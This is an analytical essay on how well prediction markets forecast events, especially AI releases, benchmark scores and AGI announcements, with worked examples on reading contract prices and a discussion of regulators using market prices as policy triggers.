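| Politics | 1.48 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.05 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.98 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.91 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

With *b* at 1.83 and *a* at 0, a political contract priced at 70 cents a week or more before closing pays out about 83% of the time. The correction is larger relative to the price for unlikely events. More than a month before closing, a 10-cent price corresponds to a probability of about 2% in politics and about 11% in entertainment.

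In most subjects, prices are closer to 50% when the deadline is further away. The cost of locking up money would produce this pattern, but Le does not test for a cause. Le also estimates that roughly half of the variation in *b* is noise. The table has no row for technology, so it gives no correction for AI contracts. On this evidence, the right correction for a long shot could be anywhere from almost nothing to a factor of five.

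### Does more trading help?

Dan Schwarz, who wrote the Asterisk essay and runs the forecasting company FutureSearch, started with about 194,000 markets on the two exchanges. He removed those he considered useless, such as sports markets, and kept 6,797 that might inform somebody, of which 5,703 had settled. He then compared prices 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement with the outcomes.

Schwarz found that among markets lasting at least 90 days, about a quarter of the total, those with more trading were more accurate. In shorter markets, he found no statistically significant relationship between trading volume and accuracy. He suggests that popular topics attract poorly informed traders and experts take time to arrive, or that a few people account for much of the volume. He also found that accuracy improved until early 2025 and has not improved since.

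Schwarz sells AI forecasts that compete with these exchanges, so he has some interest in finding fault with them, but he also describes himself as a long-standing optimist about prediction markets. A bigger problem is that he uses prices from 30 days before settlement, a date nobody knows in advance. A contract on whether a lab will release a model by 30 September settles early if the lab releases it on 3 September, and otherwise runs to the deadline. A reader therefore cannot use the result directly to judge a price today.

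### The 2024 election

Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang studied more than 2,500 political contracts in the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. They found that traders put the actual outcome above even odds 93% of the time on PredictIt, 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. In *Price as Focal Point*, Nechepurenko (2026) takes this as evidence that a platform's visibility and accuracy can be unrelated, since Polymarket had the most attention and the most money.

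*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) reaches nearly the opposite ranking. In the national race, Kalshi, Polymarket and two other markets without tight betting limits had Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185. PredictIt, which capped each trader at $850 per contract, scored 0.219, and three well-known poll-based models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

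The two studies differ mostly because they compare different things. Clinton and Huang looked at everything each exchange listed, and an exchange with more close or obscure contests will get more of them wrong. Crane and Strumpf compared forecasts of the same races, which is fairer, but their headline result rests on one event. The markets' daily Brier score of 0.166 corresponds to giving Donald Trump a chance of about 59%, and the models' 0.252 to giving him about 50%. Trump won, so the higher probability scored better. If Kamala Harris had won, the models would have beaten the markets with the same forecasts. The state results add less evidence than they seem to, because Trump won all seven battleground states and the polls erred in the same direction in most of them.

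The House races were the exception. Kalshi opened 24 contracts on individual districts six days before the election, and they drew less than $250,000 in total, or about $10,000 each, which is about the size of many AI contracts. Kalshi's prices scored 0.241, hardly better than a coin toss, while FiveThirtyEight's polling model did better, at 0.192.

Crane and Strumpf use data on Kalshi's traders to explain why money matters. Of the traders, 86% were men and half were under 30, yet prices did not lean towards their politics. People who traded more than 100 times supplied 93% of the volume, and where they lived did not predict which candidate they backed. A small group of active traders can therefore correct everyone else's bias. In a contract with 189 traders over seven months, that group may have only one or two members, or none.

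### Whether and when

In March 2025 Polymarket reported that its prices were 90.4% accurate a month before settlement, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because 74% of Polymarket's yes-or-no markets that had settled by September 2026 resolved No. Someone who priced every one of those markets at 1% would have been right 74% of the time by the same measure.

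Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Whether Is Not When*, instead measured recall, the share of events that happened that traders had priced at 50% or higher beforehand. For 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, such as military strikes, recall one day before the first public report was only 56%. For 51 scheduled central-bank decisions, it was 100%.

Timing was the main difficulty. Polymarket had markets with many different deadlines for a US strike on Iran, which happened on 28 February 2026. A week earlier, traders gave a 20% chance of a strike by 28 February and a 75% chance of one by the end of the year. Fan and colleagues divide the short-dated price by the longest-dated one, which gives 0.20/0.75, or 27%, as the chance that a strike would come by 28 February if it came at all.

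A study of 338 series of contracts, each covering one event with several deadlines, found that only about an eighth of the information in prices concerned when the event would happen. A few large accounts profited from timing, but their trades did not improve on the price in predicting whether an event would happen within days. The prices for all the deadlines together gave better near-term warnings than the price of a single contract.

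This result probably also applies to contracts on AI releases and announcements, which are likewise offered with a series of deadlines for an event whose date outsiders don't know. It is less relevant to a monthly leaderboard contract, where the date is fixed and only the winner is uncertain.

### The record of AI contracts

No study appears to have measured the calibration of AI contracts separately. The obvious test is to compare every settled contract's price 30 and 90 days before its deadline with the result. The public record of prices on those dates is incomplete, but the table gives six prices with known outcomes.

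| Contract | Price of Yes | Days before the deadline | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 by 30 June 2026 | About 95%, shortly before launch | At least 68 | Yes, 23 April | 0.003 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 by 30 September 2026 | 78%, July | 61 to 91 | Yes, 3 September | 0.05 |
| The same | 72%, 19 August | 42 | Yes | 0.08 |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 by 15 September 2026 | 59%, 19 August | 27 | Yes | 0.17 |
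| Anthropic reaches a $500 billion valuation in 2026 | 83%, March | About 300 | Yes | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5 returns to US customers by 26 June 2026 | 58%, mid-June | Under 14 | No, 1 July | 0.34 |

The GPT-6 prices come from SUN MEDIA's *OpenAI新AI模型數週內問世* (2026), the GPT-5.5 price from Miller's brief market report *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.5* (2026), and the Anthropic price from Astral Codex Ten.

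The six prices add up to 4.45, so calibrated traders would expect four or five of the contracts to pay, and five did. This is weak evidence that the prices are good forecasts. Three rows concern the same launch, so there are four separate events, and journalists tend to write about contracts on things that are about to happen.

A useful test would need far more contracts. If contracts at 70 cents pay 70% of the time, the share that pays in a sample of *n* has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/*n*). With 84 independent contracts, that is 5 percentage points, just enough to tell 70% from 80%. Each additional price level would need another 84 contracts. Contracts on AI progress are also not independent, because a surprisingly strong model can settle dozens of them at once.

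Traders were more confident that OpenAI would launch GPT-6 by the end of September than they were about the date. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had slowed the release because of cybersecurity risks, but traders still gave it a 72% chance of launching by the end of September. If the chance of a launch was the same each day from 19 August to 15 September, the 59% price implies a chance of 1 − 0.41^(15/27), or 39%, that OpenAI would launch by 3 September. Traders on Myriad, a smaller market, gave about the same chance to the week that included the launch.

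Automated collection of such data can also pick up meaningless prices. Orrery's *Will any xAI Grok model score at least 25%* shows a FrontierMath contract at 57 cents after its 28 February 2026 deadline, because Polymarket had not yet settled it. The order book held $550. An analyst could mistake the 57 cents for a final forecast.

### FrontierMath from April to September

According to Orrery, the contract on a 90% FrontierMath score was priced at 17 cents on 25 April 2026, down from about 21.5 cents a week earlier. By mid-May it had risen back to about 22 cents. The best published score was then about 52%, on the uncorrected test.

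Within a month, Claude Fable 5 had come within three points of 90% on the corrected test. On 3 September, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of Tier 4. Some of that improvement may have come from the corrections, but much of it came from AI progressing faster than traders had expected.

The 22-cent price could still score well or badly, because the contract had not settled by early December and its wording does not say which tiers count. The squared error would be 0.61 if the contract pays but only 0.05 if it does not, even though the models have done almost everything a casual reader would take the headline to mean. The size of any price rise after September would reflect how traders interpreted the wording, but it would no longer be much of a forecast of mathematical ability.

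Play-money traders did worse on a more precise question. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* copies a question from a survey by the group AI Digest and excludes the other tiers. In May its traders gave these chances for the best score by the end of the year:

| Best Tier 4 score | Chance |
|---|---|
| Below 50% | 12% |
| 50–60% | 15% |
| 60–70% | 30% |
| 70–80% | 27% |
| 80–90% | 12% |
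| 90% or more | 4% |

Their median was about 68%, and Astra scored 97.6%. Polymarket's 22 cents looks much better, but the comparison favors Polymarket because its contract could arguably pay on an easier tier too, and the cost of betting against a long shot may have held its price up.

### Other forecasters on similar questions

The mathematician Daniel Litt also underestimated AI's progress in his field. In March 2025 he bet that AI would not soon be able to write a paper worthy of a leading journal. Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* reports that he had conceded by August 2026. This is only one expert's bet, and it depended on a judgement about quality, unlike a contract on a benchmark.

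A better comparison would be between Kalshi's traders and the panel of eight forecasters who disagreed with them over the LiveBench coding leaderboard, because both groups answered the same question. But that contract has not yet settled, and it will give only one result.

The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that the best AI forecasters match superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests, and that two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026. One founder used AI tools to turn $35 into $1.9 million on Kalshi in seven months. But these results cover a mix of questions on politics, markets and culture.

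Automated traders can make the same mistake as people when a field moves quickly. In spring 2026, one on Manifold bought No at 39% in a market on whether a model would score above 80% on FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 by the end of the year. Its reasoning relied on an outdated best score of about 29%, an analysis that expected a plateau near 70%, and the view that nine months was too short for such a jump. Claude Fable 5 passed 80% in June.

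AGI forecasts from different platforms can't be compared directly because the questions differ. In late 2025, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026, according to The Information, while Manifold's traders gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036. Metaculus's long-running AGI question requires, among other things, a system that can assemble a complicated model car. A lab could announce AGI long before anyone built a robot that could do that. The evidence so far is not enough to show whether exchanges, Metaculus, expert panels or AI forecasters are best at predicting AI.

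### How to read an AI price

A reader who wants to use a price on an AI event can work through five steps:

1. Find the best buying and selling prices and take the midpoint, ignoring the headline percentage.
2. Check the spread, the depth and the date of the last trades, and compare the prices for other deadlines.
3. Allow for the cost of locked-up money, which matters most for distant deadlines and unlikely events.
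4. Read the payout criterion and estimate how often it would be met without the event of interest, or the event would happen without meeting it.
5. Ask who could move the price or decide the outcome, and what they would gain.

Kalshi's contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2030 is a good test of prices as forecasts. Around March 2026, Octagon AI, a site that analyses Kalshi's markets, listed Yes at 48 cents and No at 57, and put the chance of an announcement at 48%.

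The spread was 5 cents and the midpoint was 45.5%. Two contracts with earlier deadlines each had a spread of 1 cent, with midpoints of 15.5% for an announcement before 2027 and 27.5% for one before 2028. Few people trade these contracts on a given day, so a large order could have moved the price of any of them.

The three midpoints give the chance of an announcement in each period if none has come earlier. For 2027 it was (27.5 − 15.5)/(100 − 15.5), or 14%. For 2028 and 2029 it was about 13% a year, and for the rest of 2026 it was equivalent to about 19% a year. Traders were pricing in roughly the same chance every year, apart from a slightly higher one at the start. They had almost no view of when OpenAI would make the announcement, which fits the finding by Fan and colleagues.

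The price is an even less precise forecast because traders' money is locked up. Even though Kalshi pays 3.25% interest, a trader who could earn 10% a year elsewhere has no reason to trade at these prices if they put the chance anywhere between 27.5% and 61%. For a trader who could earn 4% on a safe deposit, the range narrows to 41–49%.

Le's corrections matter little near 50% but a great deal for the contract that expires at the end of 2026. Its price of 15.5% could imply a probability anywhere from 5% to 16%, depending on which subject AI resembles. OpenAI had made no formal announcement by early December, which was the likely outcome at either probability.

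The payout criterion causes the largest uncertainty. Let *x* be the chance that OpenAI has AGI by the end of 2029, on whatever definition the reader prefers. Let *h* be the chance that it announces AGI if it has it, and *f* the chance that it announces AGI if it does not. Then

price = *hx* + *f*(1 − *x*).

If *h* is 60% and *f* is 10%, a price of 45.5% implies that *x* is 71%. A reader who thinks OpenAI is quick to make such claims might set *h* at 90% and *f* at 30%, which implies that *x* is only 26%. Both pairs are plausible, and the price doesn't help choose between them.

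Recent events show why *f* is not close to zero. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that GPT-6 Astra had achieved AGI (Roytburg 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). It was the second such declaration that year, and TechSpot (2026) suggested that Huang was mainly trying to sell chips. His statement could not settle the contract because he does not speak for OpenAI. Polymarket's version for 2025, which Struct reproduces, would have paid on an announcement by "an official representative of the company". Greg Brockman's remarks at the launch would have given holders of Yes a stronger claim under that wording.

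Manipulation of the outcome is a minor concern, because only a few executives could make the announcement and each has far more at stake than a bet. The price is easier to manipulate, so a sudden change deserves less weight unless prices for the other deadlines and on other exchanges moved too.

Judging by the March price, traders think there is about an even chance, perhaps somewhat less, that OpenAI will say it has AGI by the end of 2029. The price supports no conclusion about whether OpenAI will actually have it.

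### Prices in the news

PredictStreet's *The Race to Singularity* (2026) reported in February that Kalshi's traders saw a 42% probability that OpenAI "will achieve AGI before the year 2030". It omitted the payout criterion, which is the main reason to be cautious about that figure. Kalshi's own headline makes the criterion easy to overlook.

News organisations increasingly have ready access to exchange prices. Dow Jones agreed in January 2026 to show Polymarket odds in its publications, including The Wall Street Journal, and Ibrahim and Zaki list similar deals between other exchanges and CNN, CNBC and Fox. They found that journalists choose which markets to cover mainly by how prominent the markets already are, and much less by how far the price has moved. An article that quotes a price also stays online after the price has moved back.

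A quoted price may reflect what journalists have already written. In late October, The Korea Times published a Reuters estimate that Anthropic's IPO would value the company at between $1.5 and $2 trillion. A week later, midpoint prices on Polymarket implied a probability of about 84% for that range, with $319,365 traded in total. The traders had probably read the estimate, so a story that quoted their prices as support for it would count the same evidence twice.

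Changes in price can be more informative than price levels. When the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, a contract tracking the company's value at flotation fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered within a day or two. Astral Codex Ten took this as a sign that the designation had done no lasting damage. That seems right, although the contract's implied valuation was only about a third of what bankers expected by October.

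AI labs have also begun to distribute prices. In July 2026, OpenAI started showing Kalshi's World Cup odds in ChatGPT (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI is showing Kalshi's World Cup odds inside ChatGPT*). Football odds raise no particular difficulty, but if OpenAI did the same with contracts on its own releases, it would be showing hundreds of millions of people a forecast of something it had already decided.

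### Prices that change the event

A forecast of what a company or government will do can change the outcome, because people can react to it. Nechepurenko calls this reflexivity and argues that a public price matters most when it lasts, several exchanges agree and the people who decide the outcome watch it. Donors, executives and journalists respond to prices more than ordinary voters do. The evidence is limited, and Nechepurenko's own index of a price's social force is partly based on assumed values.

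In one clear case, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, deliberately reacted to bets on which words the company would use on a call with investors. According to Astral Codex Ten, he ended the call by reading out several of the listed words. He later described this as trolling.

AI companies could change their behavior in response to market prices. If a market put the chance of a rival launching next week at 90%, a lab might cut short its own testing to launch first. A high price on an accident could instead lead a lab to add safeguards. If those safeguards prevented the accident, the price would count as a bad forecast in calibration studies, even though it had done more good than an accurate one.

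### Tying policy to a price

Some officials already consider using such prices as warnings. An article in the US Army's Military Intelligence Professional Bulletin proposed using Polymarket odds as leading indicators of security threats. A government could go further and adopt a rule that, for example, requires labs to pause new releases if the price of a contract on a serious AI accident within a year passes 10%.

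There is a reasonable case for regulators committing in advance to act on market prices. A regulator that has done so cannot easily give way to lobbying later. Prices change within minutes, while an official review can take months. Prices would also draw on what outsiders know, whereas regulators now depend heavily on what labs report about themselves.

The first difficulty is that a trigger can leave the price with no correct value. Suppose a regulator orders a pause whenever the price is at least 10%, and the chance of an accident is 4% with the pause and 20% without it. If the price is 20%, the regulator orders the pause, the chance falls to 4%, and traders sell. Once the price is below 10%, the regulator no longer intervenes, the chance returns to 20%, and traders buy. The economists Philip Bond, Itay Goldstein and Edward Prescott analysed this problem in 2010 for bank supervisors who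 watch share prices.

An exchange could avoid the loop with conditional contracts, which refund everyone if the stated condition is not met. One contract would cover accidents if the regulator requires extra testing, and another would cover accidents if it does not. The regulator could then compare the two prices, but they would also reflect why it might require the testing.

| | Dangerous models (30% likely) | Safer models (70% likely) |
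|---|---|---|
| Chance that the regulator requires testing | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of an accident with testing | 10% | 2% |
| Chance of an accident without testing | 20% | 4% |

Testing halves the accident risk for both dangerous and less dangerous models. But the regulator mostly requires testing when models are dangerous, so a correct price for the contract with testing is (0.27 × 10% + 0.14 × 2%)/0.41, or 7.3%. A correct price for the contract without testing is (0.03 × 20% + 0.56 × 4%)/0.59, or 4.8%. A regulator who compared the prices would wrongly conclude that testing increases the risk of accidents.

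Astral Codex Ten suggests a second pair of markets, on what the conditional prices will be just before the decision. By then traders should know which kind of model they are dealing with, so the expected prices are 4.4% with testing and 8.8% without, which is the right comparison. The method fails if the regulator still knows something traders do not, which could happen if labs shared test results with it in confidence. It also needs four active markets, and there is barely enough trading on this subject to support one.

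Prediction markets also miss many events. One day before the first report of each event, traders gave at least even odds to only 56% of the geopolitical events that Fan and colleagues studied, even though people bet large sums on wars. A threshold below even odds would catch more events but raise more false alarms, and a lab accident would probably give outsiders less warning than a military build-up.

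The benchmark contracts also raise a problem of definition. A rule that tightened oversight once a model scored 90% on FrontierMath would treat Astra as having mastered mathematics. *FrontierMath Erdős*, a follow-up test by Adamczewski and Bloom, sets 68 unsolved problems with a budget of $300 each, and Astra solved 3% of them. A trigger based on ARC-AGI-3 would also have to specify which test setup counts.

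A trigger that only opens an inquiry would avoid the worst of this. The regulator could ask the labs for evidence once the price had stayed above the threshold for a month on two exchanges. A manipulator would have to keep paying to hold the price up, and a false alarm would take some staff time but wouldn't halt a release. An inquiry also changes the chance of an accident less than an automatic pause, so traders would have less reason to sell just because the regulator was about to act. The regulator would still need other ways to find out about accidents, because a low price on a thin contract isn't evidence that the labs are safe.
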